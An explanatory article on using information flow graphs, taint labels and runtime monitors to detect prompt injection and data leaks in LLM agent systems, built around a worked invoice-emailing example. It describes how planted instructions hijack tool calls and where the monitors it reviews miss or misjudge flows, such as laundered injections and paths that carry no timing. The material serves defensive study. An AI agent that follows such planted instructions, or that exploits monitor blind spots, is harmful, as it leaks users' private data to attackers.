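# Information flow graphs for monitoring LLM agent systems

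## What an information flow graph shows about an agent system

An information flow graph is a directed graph of how information moves through a computer system. Its nodes are users, programs, data stores or single events, and an edge means that information passed from the first node to the second. In a system of large language model (LLM) agents, which are language models that act through software tools, the agents and tools are also nodes. Security teams draw these graphs to find routes that should not exist, such as one from a stranger's text to a payment tool or from a private record to an outsider's inbox.

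### The agent loop

A language model takes in text and produces more text. A developer makes it into an agent by running it in a loop. A program assembles a context from the developer's instructions, the user's request and whatever has happened in the run so far. The model takes this context and writes either a reply or a tool call, which is a structured request such as "send this text to this address". The program executes the call, appends the result to the context and runs the model again.

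*Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) formalizes this loop in a way that suits graphs, by treating an agent as a function. Its inputs are the context and a set of incoming events (a user's query, a tool's result, or a passage from a database). Its outputs are a reply in natural language and a set of actions, each of which is either a tool call with its arguments or a message to another agent. A round begins with a query and ends when the agent produces no further action. Each of these events has a sender and a receiver, so a log of them already contains most of a graph. Some multi-agent systems broadcast messages to all agents, and others pass them from one agent to the next. In both, text that one agent has read can be reworded and passed to an agent with more powerful tools.

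Information can flow through an agent system in two harmful ways. First, untrusted content can steer the agent's actions. The model reads its context as a single stretch of text and has no dependable way to tell the user's instructions from instructions that somebody planted in a web page or an email. When an agent follows planted instructions, the attack is called an indirect prompt injection, and the agent has become a confused deputy. This security term, much older than LLMs, means a trusted party that is led into using its powers for a less trusted party that lacks them. Ji and colleagues give the example of a phone app that has no permission to read the user's location but gets it through the system settings app. Second, private data can reach the wrong party. An injection can cause this, but so can an agent that pastes too much into an email.

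*Ghost in the Agent* (Cai, Wen and Tang, 2026) defines a source as any tool whose return value may contain attacker-controlled content, and a sink as any tool whose use may affect security, such as one that sends mail or executes code. To cover the second harm, sources must also include tools that return private records.

### One invoice, two runs

Suppose a user asks an assistant to email an invoice total to the supplier whose address is in the latest message. The assistant has three tools. `read_message` returns the latest message, which anyone might have written, so its output is untrusted. `read_invoice` returns the company's invoice, which is private. `send_email` is the sink.

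The graph of this run has four edges. Three lead to the agent, from the user (the request), `read_message` and `read_invoice`. The fourth leads from the agent to the sink, `send_email`, which sends the email to whoever owns the address. Both the untrusted message and the private invoice therefore have a path to the sink.

Now suppose the message contains planted instructions, and the agent follows them and emails the whole invoice to an attacker. The graph has the same nodes and edges as for the legitimate task, so the two can't be told apart by its shape. The legitimate task needs both routes because the agent can get the address only from the untrusted message and the total only from the private invoice. A rule that forbids any path from `read_message` to `send_email` would therefore block the task as well as the attack.

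Cai and colleagues describe a research agent that reads web pages with one tool and writes a report with another. A rule that flags any flow from the first tool to the second catches the run in which hidden text on a page got a patient's details into the report, but it would also flag ordinary research in which no sensitive content moved.

The definition of an attack that Ji and colleagues use helps explain why the path is such a blunt signal. They call it privilege escalation when an agent takes any action outside the minimal set that the user's request requires, and they count each action's arguments as part of the action. The hijacked email is an attack by this definition because the agent used the right tool with the wrong arguments. But they concede that the minimal set comes from an oracle and is often unknown in advance. A monitor can't observe what the user needed, so it has to use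 the routes it can observe as a stand-in.

The stand-in is still useful, mostly when a route is missing. If the user had asked only for a summary of the message, the run would have no reason to contain an edge to `send_email`, so finding one would be alarming. If the agent never opened the message, then whatever went wrong with the email did not start with the message, provided the graph is complete, which is a big assumption.

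An edge also shows only that information moved from one place to another. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of how researchers trace agent runs, distinguishes between what happened in a run, what influenced an outcome, and what evidence supports that outcome. In the invoice run, the edge from `read_message` to the agent records that the text of the message entered the context. It doesn't show whether that text determined the recipient or whether the address in it belongs to the supplier.

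### Labels and joins

Most of the theory behind these graphs comes from work on military computers in the 1970s. Denning (1976), in *A Lattice Model of Secure Information Flow*, objected that the access controls of her day governed immediate access to a file but ignored the paths that a whole set of permissions opens up. Sandhu (1993), in *Lattice-Based Access Control Models*, gives an example. Tom lets Dick, but not Harry, read a private file. Dick uses a text editor that Harry supplied, and the editor secretly copies the file to a place where Harry can read it. No single step violates a permission. An agent that follows a planted instruction is much like Dick's editor, because it uses legitimate access for somebody else's purpose.

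Denning's remedy is to attach a security class, or label, to every object and to state which flows between labels the policy allows. She writes $A \to B$ when information of class $A$ may flow into class $B$. A second operation, the join, written $A \oplus B$, gives the label of anything computed from an input of class $A$ and an input of class $B$. A value computed from $a_1, \dots, a_n$ may flow into an object $b$ only if

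$$\underline{a_1} \oplus \dots \oplus \underline{a_n} \to \underline{b},$$

where the underline stands for "the label of". Some objects have a fixed label, and others take on a new label whenever their contents change.

Under mild assumptions, the labels form a lattice, which is a finite, partially ordered set in which any two labels have a least upper bound. The join of two labels is that bound. Denning derives the assumptions from consistency. If data may go from $A$ to $B$ and from $B$ to $C$, the policy must also allow $A$ to $C$, because otherwise two allowed steps would produce a forbidden flow. The join is the higher level for ranked levels such as secret and top secret, and the union for categories such as medical and financial.

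Two older models supply the labels that agent monitors use most. The Bell and LaPadula model, from *Secure Computer Systems* (1973), protects confidentiality. In Sandhu's statement of its rules, a process may read an object only if the process's level is at least as high as the object's, and may write to an object only if the object's level is at least as high as the process's. The write rule applies to programs, not people. A person with a secret clearance may write an unclassified letter because the organisation trusts people to leave the secrets out, but a program may have a hidden function like the one in Harry's editor. An LLM agent surely counts as a program under this rule.

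Biba's model, from MITRE's *Integrity Considerations for Secure Computer Systems* (1977), does the same for integrity. Its strict policy lets a process read only data at least as trustworthy as itself and modify only data no more trustworthy than itself. The report also describes a gentler policy, the low-water mark, which lets a process read anything but lowers its integrity to the lowest level it has read. An agent that opens a stranger's email loses integrity in much the same way. The report warns that a process can lose the ability to modify objects it needs to modify, and that the only remedy is to restart it. This is an early description of label creep, the spread of restrictive labels until ordinary actions fail.

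Sandhu shows that the two models can be combined in one lattice. One model stops secrets from flowing down and the other stops untrusted data from flowing up, but the directions differ only because of how the scales are drawn. If low integrity is put at the top of its scale, information may flow upwards in both models, and a pair of labels, one from each model, behaves as a single label. The combined lattice runs from public and trusted at the bottom to private and untrusted at the top.

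That is enough to compute the label of the assistant's context. Take the user's request as public and trusted and, to keep things simple, the message as public:

| Event | Label of the new data | Label of the context afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The user's request arrives | public, trusted | public, trusted |
| `read_message` returns | public, untrusted | public, untrusted |
| `read_invoice` returns | private, trusted | private, untrusted |

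The last row is the join: (public, untrusted) $\oplus$ (private, trusted) = (private, untrusted). Reading the invoice before the message gives the same result. After both reads, the context has the highest label in the lattice. If the policy demands public text and a trustworthy choice of recipient, an email to an outside address requires the lowest label. The lattice therefore forbids the flow, even in the honest run.

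So a usable system needs declassification, a controlled decision to relax a label. Sandhu notes in a footnote that a policy may let secret data reach the public only through a sanitising process. This breaks the rule that if data may flow from A to B and from B to C, it may also flow directly from A to C, so he treats it as an exception outside the lattice. The invoice errand needs two such decisions. Somebody has to decide that the total, but not the rest of the invoice, may go to the supplier. Somebody also has to decide that an address from an untrusted message is good enough to send to, perhaps after checking it against the supplier's file. The lattice shows that these decisions are needed but doesn't help make them.

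### Flows without content

In the errand so far, content moves: the address and the total both turn up in the email. Denning calls this explicit flow and sets it against implicit flow, for which she gives a one-line program:

`if a = 0 then b := 0`

If $b$ starts out nonzero, anyone who looks at $b$ afterwards learns whether $a$ was 0, even when the assignment never runs. Information flows from $a$ to $b$ although no statement copies anything between them.

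Agents often act on information without copying it into their output. Suppose the user had asked the assistant to send the total only if the latest message requests it. The message then determines whether an email is sent, even though none of its text appears in the email. Cai and colleagues apply the distinction between explicit and implicit flows to agents. A flow is explicit if fragments of the source appear in the later data, possibly transformed, and implicit if the source controls the agent's decision without its content appearing. Their example of an implicit flow is a poisoned search result that changes which tool the agent calls next.

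A stronger property, noninterference, covers both kinds of flow. It requires that two runs which differ only in their private inputs produce identical public outputs. The integrity version requires that two runs which differ only in their untrusted inputs take the same guarded actions. Denning and Denning (1977), in *Certification of Programs for Secure Information Flow*, described a compile-time check that can prove that supposedly nonconfidential results do not depend on confidential input. The invoice errand fails both versions by design, because the email depends on the total and its recipient depends on the address in the message. Plain noninterference is therefore too strict for this assistant, and the practical question is which dependences to allow.

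### From variables to model calls

Taint tracking labels data while a program runs. It marks data at a source, carries the mark through every step that copies or transforms the data, and checks for it at the sink. Enck, Gilbert and colleagues (2014), in *TaintDroid*, built it into Android phones to find out what apps did with private data. Their system stores a 32-bit tag beside each variable, with one bit for each kind of private data, such as location or phone number. The interpreter that runs the app updates the tags instruction by instruction. Storing a constant in a variable clears its tag, copying a variable copies its tag, and adding two variables gives the result the union of their tags, which is Denning's join for sets of categories. At the network interface, the system logs the tag, the app and the destination. In tests of 30 popular apps in 2010, 15 sent users' locations to advertising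 servers. The tracking slowed a processor-heavy benchmark by 32% but made no noticeable difference to interactive apps.

Taint tracking works in an ordinary program because each assignment is visible. When the interpreter executes `c = a + b`, a tracker inside it can record that `c` depends only on `a` and `b`, apart from implicit flows, which TaintDroid does not track.

A model call does not show which parts of the input affected the output. A language model computes each output token (a word or piece of a word) from all the tokens in its context, so any input token may affect any output token. The model may have copied the address in the email from the message, or it may have picked that address because of some other sentence. Cai and colleagues add that models routinely summarise and paraphrase, so searching for matching strings does not work, and that the equivalent of an if-statement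 happens inside the network's weights and does not appear in the log.

TaintDroid had a smaller version of this problem because Android apps call some functions in native code, which runs outside the interpreter, where TaintDroid cannot track data. For a large class of these functions, Enck and colleagues gave the result the union of all the arguments' tags, a crude rule that causes some false alarms. If a model call is treated as a native function whose argument is the entire context, the same rule becomes conservative propagation, in which everything the model writes inherits the join of the labels on everything it was given. Sandhu states the general principle that without knowing what a program does, one has to assume that every possible flow occurs.

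Conservative propagation loses precision, as TaintDroid's false alarms illustrate. TaintDroid keeps a single tag for a whole array, so if an app puts one private and one harmless value into an array and then takes out the harmless one, that value is marked private. The subscriber number on a phone's SIM card caused a bigger problem. It includes country and network codes that Android uses as configuration when it communicates other data, so marking the number as private caused what the TaintDroid paper calls an explosion of tainted information. An agent's context is like that array but holds far more. Under conservative propagation, every word of the assistant's email, including the greeting, is marked private and untrusted, and so is the recipient's address, in both the honest run and the hijacked one. More precise tracking requires estimating how much each input influenced the output inside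 the model call, and those estimates can be wrong.

### Recording, alerting and blocking

How much this imprecision matters depends on what the monitor does with its findings.

Some monitors only record. TaintDroid logs a leak without blocking it. NeuroTaint, an auditor built by Cai and colleagues, analyzes the execution log after the run and flags the routes it finds so that a person can judge whether they were harmful. The 1977 MITRE report included a variant of the low-water mark that blocks nothing and records a "current corruption level" for each object, which is the lowest integrity of any information that could have gone into it. A false alarm in a record takes an analyst some time to check. The weakness of only recording is that the attacker already has the invoice by the time anyone opens the log.

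SEAgent, the monitor that Ji and colleagues propose, checks each run's graph against a policy that can allow a pending action, block it or ask the user. Asking could help in the invoice run because the user knows what the errand required, information the monitor lacks, and can compare the recipient and text with what they had in mind. But a rule based only on the information's route would ask the same question about every legitimate invoice, and a user who has approved forty emails in a row is unlikely to read the next one closely.

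Blocking is the most demanding use of the graph because the monitor has to intercept each tool call before it executes, with every relevant edge already in place. According to the MITRE report, such a component, called a reference monitor, must cover every access and be protected from unauthorized modification, and its designers must be able to prove that it enforces the policy. Even correct refusals can leak information. Denning points out that a program with access to a secret number could deliberately attempt that many forbidden operations, and its owner could then learn the number by counting the listed refusals. A more pressing problem for the assistant is that a blocker enforcing the labels in the table above, with no declassification, would stop the hijacked email but also prevent the assistant from sending suppliers anything.

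## Building the graph: possible flows before a run, actual flows during it

A developer can draw an information flow graph of the invoice assistant before it runs, using its list of tools and its source code, or while it runs, using the log. The first graph contains every flow that the design permits, and the second contains only those that took place. An edge from `read_message` to the agent looks the same in both, but in the first it means that a message could enter the agent's context, and in the second it means that one did.

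### What the tools allow

The simplest graph of possible flows can be built from little more than a list of the agent's tools. Many agents get their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for servers to offer and describe tools to agents. Invariant Labs (2025), a security research group, proposed searching such toolsets for toxic flows, which are sequences of tool uses that would lead to a security violation at runtime, even if each tool works as its designer intended.

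Snyk, the security company that had announced its purchase of the group a month earlier, explained the method in *Unmasking the Toxic Flow Analysis* (2025). The analyser first builds a flow graph of all the sequences in which the agent might use its tools. It labels each tool by how trustworthy its output is, how sensitive its data is and whether it could carry data out of the system. It then finds and scores the dangerous sequences, which are those that combine instructions from an untrusted party, access to private data and a way to send data out. Security researchers call this combination the lethal trifecta. Snyk's *Understanding Toxic Flows in MCP and the Hidden Risk of AI-Native Systems* gives the example of a coding assistant that reads bug reports from strangers, can open a project's configuration files and can send web requests to any address.

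An analyst can find a toxic flow in a single agent by checking whether it has at least one tool of each dangerous kind. This is enough because every tool's result enters the same context and the model may call any tool next, so any tool can follow any other. Invariant Labs argues that the analyst has to consider every possible subset of tools, since an agent may combine them in any way. The invoice assistant's three tools form eight subsets, of which only the full set completes the trifecta, while twenty tools form more than a million. The simpler check avoids going through them all. The graph is more useful when the tools belong to several agents, because then it matters which agent can pass text to which.

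The invoice assistant fails this check on its tool list alone. The finding is correct, because an attacker's message could cause the whole invoice to leave the company, and permanent, because the task needs all three tools. Scores help an analyst decide which findings to look at first, and Snyk suggests basing them on the type of data, the ease of exploitation, the breadth of access and the nature of the sink. Snyk also recommends repeating the analysis whenever the tools change. This makes sense because a single general-purpose web client could complete the trifecta for many agents at once.

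It is hard to judge how well this works because Invariant Labs' announcement contains no figures on how many flows its scanner finds or how many of them an attacker could use. The technology consultancy Thoughtworks rated the technique "Assess" in *Toxic flow analysis for AI* (2025) and described it as still in its early stages.

### What the code allows

A tool list shows what an agent can call but not what the surrounding program does with the arguments and results. Static analysers work this out from the program's source code, without running it. They have long been able to trace a value from one function to another, but many connections in agent programs are hidden inside frameworks, the libraries developers use to build agents.

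*AgentFlow* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a short program. A research agent can search the web and hand work over to an operations agent, which can send email once a person approves. The two agents also share a stored session. The developer configures the agents with `tools=[...]`, which gives an agent its tools, and `handoff(...)`, which names the agent that may take over. Neither setting is an ordinary function call, so a conventional analyser can miss the connection between the web search and the email.

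The AgentFlow analyser has rules for translating 143 such constructs, from five frameworks, into a graph of the program. The nodes are agents, prompts, models, tools, memory stores and control policies, such as the approval step. Some edges link components that belong together, and others link an agent to the tools and agents it can trigger. Data edges run from prompts to agents, from agents to tools and back, between agents, and into and out of memory. If one agent writes to the shared session and another reads from it, the graph contains a path between them through the session, even if they never exchange a message.

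AgentFlow reports a prompt-to-tool risk for a prompt $p$, an agent $a$ and a sensitive tool $c$ when

$$(p,a) \in R_{pa}, \quad (a,c) \in R_{ac} \quad \text{and} \quad (a,c) \in E_{arg}.$$

These conditions mean that data from the prompt can reach the agent, and that the agent can trigger the tool and supplies its arguments. The search starts from prompts and instructions, so it would flag the invoice assistant because the user's own request can affect an email. To find the route from a stranger's message, an analyst would have to start from the result of `read_message` instead, and the graph already has the edge needed for that.

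Wang and colleagues ran AgentFlow on 5,399 Python projects from GitHub, at a median of 14 seconds per project. It reported risks in 238 of them (4.4%), and in more than half of these the tool at the end of the path could send something outside. The researchers read the code behind 100 reports and judged 73 to be real vulnerabilities. In 25 of the 27 false alarms, AgentFlow traced the data path correctly but overestimated the harm the tool at the end of it could do, because the tool only read local files, ran read-only database queries or worked as a restricted calculator.

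The researchers also inspected 100 agents that had privileged tools but that AgentFlow had not reported, and found nine missed risks. Most involved custom wrappers around tools, or tools that the program attaches dynamically. AgentFlow left more than 5,000 projects unflagged. If many of those contain agents with privileged tools, even nine missed risks per hundred agents could add up to more than the number it found.

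In a comparison on 60 projects, AgentFlow recovered a median of 28 edges per project, while two earlier tools recovered medians of zero and two. Neither earlier tool recovered any data edges. These counts may include incorrect edges.

*Beyond Predefined Sinks* (Cui, 2026), a preprint that has not been peer reviewed, starts from the other end of the path. Its analyser, AgentSecGraph, finds every operation in the code that could have a security effect, such as running a command or writing a file, and builds a small graph around each one. The graph records evidence of whether an agent's input may reach the operation and whether anything guards it. In Cui's example, three tools contain the same command-running operation, so they would look identical in a list of sinks. One passes the agent's input straight into the command, another overwrites the input with a constant first, and the third checks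 the input against a list of allowed values.

Across 67 repositories, AgentSecGraph found 23,866 such operations in 51 minutes on a laptop. It found evidence that input could reach the operation in 41% of cases, and evidence of a possible guard in 13%. It found a possible input path for 84% of file writes but only 11% of calls to external tools, the category that matters most for an assistant like the one in the invoice example. Cui warns that such differences reflect the analyser, which follows values only through nearby code, and do not show which operations are more dangerous.

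Cui also measured how much security-relevant context each representation preserved in nine test cases. The full graph kept 91.1%, compared with 40.0% for a simpler graph and 20.0% for the sink alone. However, Cui made both simpler versions by removing information from the full graph, so they could hardly have scored higher than it did.

### Why these graphs overstate what will happen

Most routes in a graph of possible flows never lead to harm. Cui reproduced 22 sensitive behaviours in controlled tests. One was a confirmed vulnerability and one was awaiting disclosure. The other 20 didn't count as vulnerabilities under the tested conditions, because of guards or limits on their use. Cui selected these cases, so they don't give a rate for agent programs in general, but they show that a path can be possible without allowing a working attack.

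A graph built before a run has to include flows that may never happen, because the agent's next step depends on the model's output at runtime. An analyser can't tell from the research agent's code whether the model will search the web, hand the work over or do neither. AgentFlow includes every transition the program permits so that it doesn't miss a flow. AgentSecGraph gives its edges names such as `may_data_depend_on` and `may_guard`, which is helpful because readers are less likely to mistake a possibility for something that happened.

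The invoice assistant's graph always contains the edge to `send_email`, so it can't show that an email is out of place when the user has asked only for a summary. Such graphs can also leave out real flows, as the nine missed risks show.

Static graphs mainly help developers make decisions before a run. A developer who sees the route from messages to email can give the two tools to separate agents and restrict what passes between them, or add an approval step. AgentFlow draws an approval step as a node between the agent and the tool, so a missing one is easy to spot. Wang and colleagues also suggest using the static graph to choose which paths to test by running the program.

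### Building the graph during the run

SEAgent, the monitor that Ji and colleagues propose, builds its graph as the agent works. They call this graph the System View and write it as $G = (V, E)$, where $V$ is the set of nodes (users, agents, tools and retrieval databases) and $E$ is the set of directed edges. At the start of a round, the graph contains only the user $u$ and the first agent $a$:

$$V = \{u, a\}, \quad E = \{(u, a)\}.$$

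SEAgent then updates it according to four rules:

- When an agent $a$ calls a tool $t$, SEAgent adds a new node for that particular call, with its own identifier and the call's arguments attached, and an edge $(a, t)$.
- When the call completes and returns a result, SEAgent adds the edge $(t, a)$.
- When an agent retrieves text from a database $d$, SEAgent adds the database and the edge $(d, a)$.
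- When an agent $a_1$ sends a message to an agent $a_2$, SEAgent adds the recipient, if it is new, and the edge $(a_1, a_2)$.

The invoice errand produces the following graph:

| Event | New nodes | New edge |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes the request | user, assistant | user → assistant |
| The assistant calls `read_message` | `read_message` | assistant → `read_message` |
| The message comes back | none | `read_message` → assistant |
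| The assistant calls `read_invoice` | `read_invoice` | assistant → `read_invoice` |
| The invoice comes back | none | `read_invoice` → assistant |
| The assistant calls `send_email` | `send_email`, with the recipient and text attached | assistant → `send_email` |
| The tool confirms that it sent the email | none | `send_email` → assistant |

This graph has seven edges. The simpler graph of the same run has four because it leaves out the two read requests and the final confirmation. Read requests can matter for security because they can also send data out. For example, if an agent puts the invoice total into a web search, it discloses the total to the search company.

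SEAgent checks its policies at the sixth row, when the graph has a node for the email but the email hasn't been sent. If it blocks the call, the seventh edge never appears. In Ji and colleagues' two-agent example, a text message contains a planted request to uninstall an app. The agent that reads messages passes the request to the agent that manages settings, which calls the uninstall tool. The graph then has a path from the user through both agents to a node for the uninstall call, with the app's name attached. SEAgent blocks the call, so that node has no edge leading back, and an analyst can tell that the agent attempted the action but didn't complete it.

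The other two rules would apply if the invoice errand were designed slightly differently. If the assistant looked up the supplier in a company database, the graph would gain an edge from the database to the assistant. If the assistant gave the finished text to a separate mail agent, the path from the message to the email would run through both agents.

That last variation exposes a weakness, because the edges, as Ji and colleagues define them, don't record times. Suppose the assistant sends the mail agent a harmless note, then reads the untrusted message, and the mail agent then sends an email based on the note. The graph contains a path from `read_message` through both agents to `send_email`, although the message couldn't have influenced the note. SEAgent clears the graph at the end of each round, which limits how many of these false paths build up but doesn't prevent them within a round.

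### How fine the nodes should be

The false path arises because the System View has only one node for each agent. The coarsest graphs also have only one node for each tool. Such a graph of the invoice assistant has five nodes (the user, the assistant and the three tools) however long the run lasts, so it takes little storage and is easy to read. But if the assistant emails a colleague before it opens the message and emails the supplier afterwards, both emails share one node, and both appear to depend on the message. SEAgent gives each tool call its own node, which keeps the two emails and their arguments separate. The false dependence remains, though, because both calls come from the assistant's single node, which connects the message to both emails once the message has come back.

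A graph of single events can avoid this by linking each call only to the data that went into it. Chinaei (2026), in *Causality Laundering*, describes a monitor called ARM that has separate nodes for each tool call and for the data that it returns (and for each call that the monitor refuses). One kind of edge leads from a call to its output, and another leads from a piece of data to a later call that uses it as input. A chain of calls therefore looks like this:

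$$c_1 \to d_1 \to c_2 \to d_2 \to c_3.$$

Each piece of data $u$ has a trust level $\tau(u)$. There are five levels, with tool descriptions at the bottom, because a malicious server can alter them, then untrusted tool output, trusted tool output, user input and system instructions. The trust of a call $v$ is the lowest level found anywhere upstream of it:

$$\text{MinTrust}(v) = \min_{u \,\in\, \text{data upstream of } v} \tau(u).$$

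This applies the join for integrity along a path. By default, ARM blocks a call whose trust is below that of trusted tool output. In one of Chinaei's tests, text from an untrusted email passed through a formatting tool before reaching `send_email`. A simpler check, which looked only for the text earlier in the run, allowed the call because the formatting tool had produced the text. ARM traced the path back to the untrusted email and blocked the call.

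An event graph needs more storage as the run gets longer, but this is a minor problem. Chinaei measured less than a millisecond per check on graphs of ordinary size, and search time grows in proportion to the number of nodes and edges. Knowing which data went into which call is harder. ARM's procedure takes a list of inputs as given, but when an agent rewrites everything it reads, somebody has to work out that list.

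ARM can also split a structured result, such as a database record, into fields. If $d$ is the whole record and $k_i$ is the name of a field, the field's trust level is

$$\tau(f_i) = \begin{cases} \omega(k_i) & \text{if the developer has set a level for } k_i \\ \tau(d) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

A contact's name may then be trusted while the email address, which an outsider supplied, is not. In Chinaei's test, a contact tool returned a record containing an attacker's address. The simpler check allowed an email to that address because the address had appeared before, while ARM blocked the email because the address field was untrusted.

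These tests show that the extra nodes can make a difference, but give little evidence of how often they would. Chinaei built three scenarios by hand, each designed so that one feature of the graph would decide the outcome, and compared ARM with a deliberately minimal alternative. The tests also don't measure how often ARM would block legitimate work.

Fields would help with part of the invoice errand. If `read_invoice` returns the total and the bank details as separate fields, a monitor that also tracked confidentiality could let the total go to the supplier and hold back the rest. The recipient is harder to handle because the address comes from an untrusted message. ARM would therefore refuse the email by default, even in the honest run. With a field node for the address, somebody would only have to decide whether that address may receive an email, rather than whether anything in the message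 may influence one. But this works only if the message tool returns the address as a field, which it can't do if the supplier typed it in the middle of a paragraph.

Field labels also need care, since the developer has to supply them. Chinaei points out that splitting a record into fields adds nothing if every field inherits the level of the whole record. In ARM's definition, the edge runs from the field to the record, so a call that uses only the contact's name inherits nothing from the untrusted address beside it or from whatever led to the record. A wrong label can therefore be worse than none, because if a developer marks a field as trusted by mistake, the graph has no other path that would reveal the problem.

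### Logged edges and inferred edges

Every edge in the System View corresponds to an event in the log, such as a call, a result or a message. In ARM, an edge from a piece of data to a later call means that the data went into that call, which is a stronger claim that the log may not support. A monitor should distinguish logged edges from inferred ones, because a wrong inference can add a false route to the graph or hide a real one.

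Hossain and Haldar (2026), in *Structurally Close, Temporally Distant*, examined how much structure the log can supply without any guesswork. They began with a sequence graph, which joins each event in a run only to the next one. They then built an influence graph, which keeps those edges and adds provenance edges according to four rules:

- A write to a stored item leads to a later read of the same item.
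- A result that contains an identifier, such as a transaction number, leads to a later call whose log entry lists exactly that identifier as a source.
- A message from the assistant leads to each tool call that it contains.
- A tool call leads to its result.

The rules connect events without using a language model to judge which are related or software to compare their wording. If the assistant saves the supplier's address in a note, works on other errands for twenty steps and then fetches the note to send the email, the first rule joins the save directly to the fetch, while the sequence graph puts them more than twenty steps apart.

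Hossain and Haldar measured this difference for pairs consisting of an injection and a sensitive action. The sequence distance $D_T$ is the shortest path between the two in the sequence graph, and the influence distance $D_I$ is the shortest path in the influence graph. The gap is

$$G = D_T - D_I.$$

The distance between two events in the sequence graph minus their distance in the influence graph can't be negative, because the influence graph contains every edge of the sequence graph. The comparison covered 360 runs of long tasks in AgentDojo, a test environment for injection attacks, with four models from OpenAI and Anthropic. The two distances differed for 96.9% of 454 pairs, with a median gap of 9 edges. In one run of 26 events, the injection came 16 steps before the email, but a path of five edges in the influence graph joined them.

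The rule that joins a call to its result is debatable, since the two are arguably a single event. Without it, 91.0% of pairs still had a gap, but the median gap fell to 3. The choice of tasks matters more, because half of the attacks relied on saving something and retrieving it later, which the first rule detects. On banking tasks with no saved notes and much shorter runs, the graph without the call-result rule showed a gap for only 33.8% of 231 pairs, and the median gap was zero.

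A short path was not a good sign of danger either. Hossain and Haldar tested whether a larger gap went with more successful attacks, using the 274 pairs from GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, and found no significant link ($p = 0.088$) after accounting for sequence distance, type of attack and model. The number of steps between the injection and the action was a better predictor, as attacks succeeded less often when there were more steps. With the two Anthropic models, every pair had a gap, yet attacks almost never succeeded. Hossain and Haldar describe what they measured as candidate pathways.

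They also tried using the distances to block actions. They replayed the same 274 decisions and refused any action within $k$ edges of an untrusted source. With $k$ at 2 or 3, the influence graph caught five more of the 201 attack actions than the sequence graph did, without blocking any more of the 73 harmless ones, but the gain was not statistically significant ($p = 0.0625$). With $k$ at 8, it caught 48 more attack actions than the sequence graph but also blocked 15 more harmless ones.

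The sequence edges join every event to the next, so a path leads from each event to everything that happens later, and the graph can never rule out a flow from an earlier event to a later one. A developer could remove these edges, but then the graph would lose flows that pass through the model's context and leave no other trace. In the invoice run, the assistant reads an address in a message and types it into an email. Unless the log entry for the email lists the message as a source, their order is the only recorded connection between them.

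## Checking where each tool argument came from

A rule based only on routes treats an email as one sink with one history, even though its arguments may need different sources. In the errand, the recipient should come from the latest message and the amount from the invoice. Suppose the invoice is in dollars and the assistant opens a web page to look up the exchange rate. The page then has a legitimate path to `send_email`, because the converted total depends on it. If somebody has planted an address on that page and the assistant sends the email there, the graph has the same routes as in a run without the attack. A monitor that records the sources of each argument can distinguish the two runs, because the page supplied the recipient in the attack but only the exchange rate in the normal run.

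### One edge for each argument

Sequeira, Iqbal and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-Sentry*, describe a monitor that records sources in this way. Its graph has a node for the user's prompt, $u$, and one for each tool call, $c_1, \dots, c_n$. For every argument $a_k$ of a call, the monitor stores the value and a set of sources $s_k$, which may include the prompt and any earlier calls. It draws an edge from each source to the call and labels the edge with the argument's name. A source function then turns this set of calls into a set of tools:

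$$\text{src}(c_i, a_k) = \{\text{origin}(x) : x \in s_k\}.$$

Here the origin of a call $c_j$ is the tool it used, written $t_j$, and the origin of $u$ is simply the user's prompt.

In the honest run, the recipient came from `read_message`, and the email's text came from `read_invoice` and `open_page`. In the hijacked run, the recipient came from `open_page`.

The monitor also counts how many untrusted tools in a row a value has passed through:

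$$\text{depth}_U(s_k) = \max_{c_j \in s_k} \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if } t_j \text{ is not untrusted} \\ 1 + \max_{a_l \in \text{args}(c_j)} \text{depth}_U(s_l) & \text{if } t_j \text{ is untrusted,} \end{cases}$$

where an empty set of sources has depth 0. An address that the assistant takes straight from the message has depth 1. Now suppose the message contains only a link to the supplier's contact page, and the assistant opens the page and finds the address there. The recipient came from `open_page`, whose own argument, the link, came from `read_message`, so

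$$\text{depth}_U(\text{recipient}) = 1 + \text{depth}_U(\text{link}) = 1 + (1 + 0) = 2.$$

Sequeira and colleagues treat a depth of two or more as the sign of a laundered injection. Legitimate tasks, including this one, can also reach that depth, so one version of their monitor warns only when the depth exceeds the longest chain in earlier legitimate runs. The recursion stops at the first trusted tool, so if the message supplies a name and the assistant looks it up in the company's contacts, the recipient has depth 0, even though a stranger's message determined whose address the assistant looked up.

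### How Agent-Sentry uses the graph

Agent-Sentry examines each tool call before it runs, in up to three stages. First, a classifier labels the call as allow, block or ambiguous. The learned version of the classifier computes 17 features of the graph, such as the fraction of arguments that came from untrusted tools, and estimates the probability that the call is malicious. It allows calls below 0.33, blocks those at 0.66 or above and sends the rest to the next stage. A simpler version combines 11 handwritten checks.

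The monitor then checks the arguments of an ambiguous call against a list of values from earlier legitimate runs. The list covers recipients, account numbers and other values that recur, but not free text. A listed value passes only if it also came from a trusted source. A language model judges any calls this check doesn't resolve, using the user's request, the proposed call and short excerpts from the untrusted sources.

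The source requirement exists because an address that is right for one task can be wrong for another. In one test, the user asked only to delete a calendar event, but planted text led the agent to try to email a woman who was a legitimate recipient in other tasks. A list of approved addresses would either allow this email or block legitimate emails to her. Agent-Sentry's judge blocked it because the user hadn't asked for any email.

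In the invoice errand, the list isn't enough to decide whether to allow the email, even if the supplier's address is on it, because the address came from an untrusted message. The judge would probably allow the email, since the user told the assistant to take the address from that message.

Sequeira and colleagues replayed recorded runs of seven agents, some from their own collection of 5,380 runs and some from AgentDojo and AgentDyn, a newer set of more open-ended tasks. The table gives the share of legitimate runs that Agent-Sentry allowed, followed by the share of successful attacks that it blocked:

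| Data used to fit the monitor | Data used to test it | Learned classifier | Handwritten checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Their own runs | Held-out runs from the same collection | 96.4%, 96.8% | 89.3%, 95.3% |
| Their own runs | AgentDojo and AgentDyn | 64.4%, 90.9% | 79.1%, 95.0% |
| Mainly AgentDojo and AgentDyn | Held-out runs from the same two sets | 69.1%, 91.2% | 87.1%, 93.2% |
| AgentDojo and AgentDyn | The same runs | not reported | 95.1%, 94.3% |

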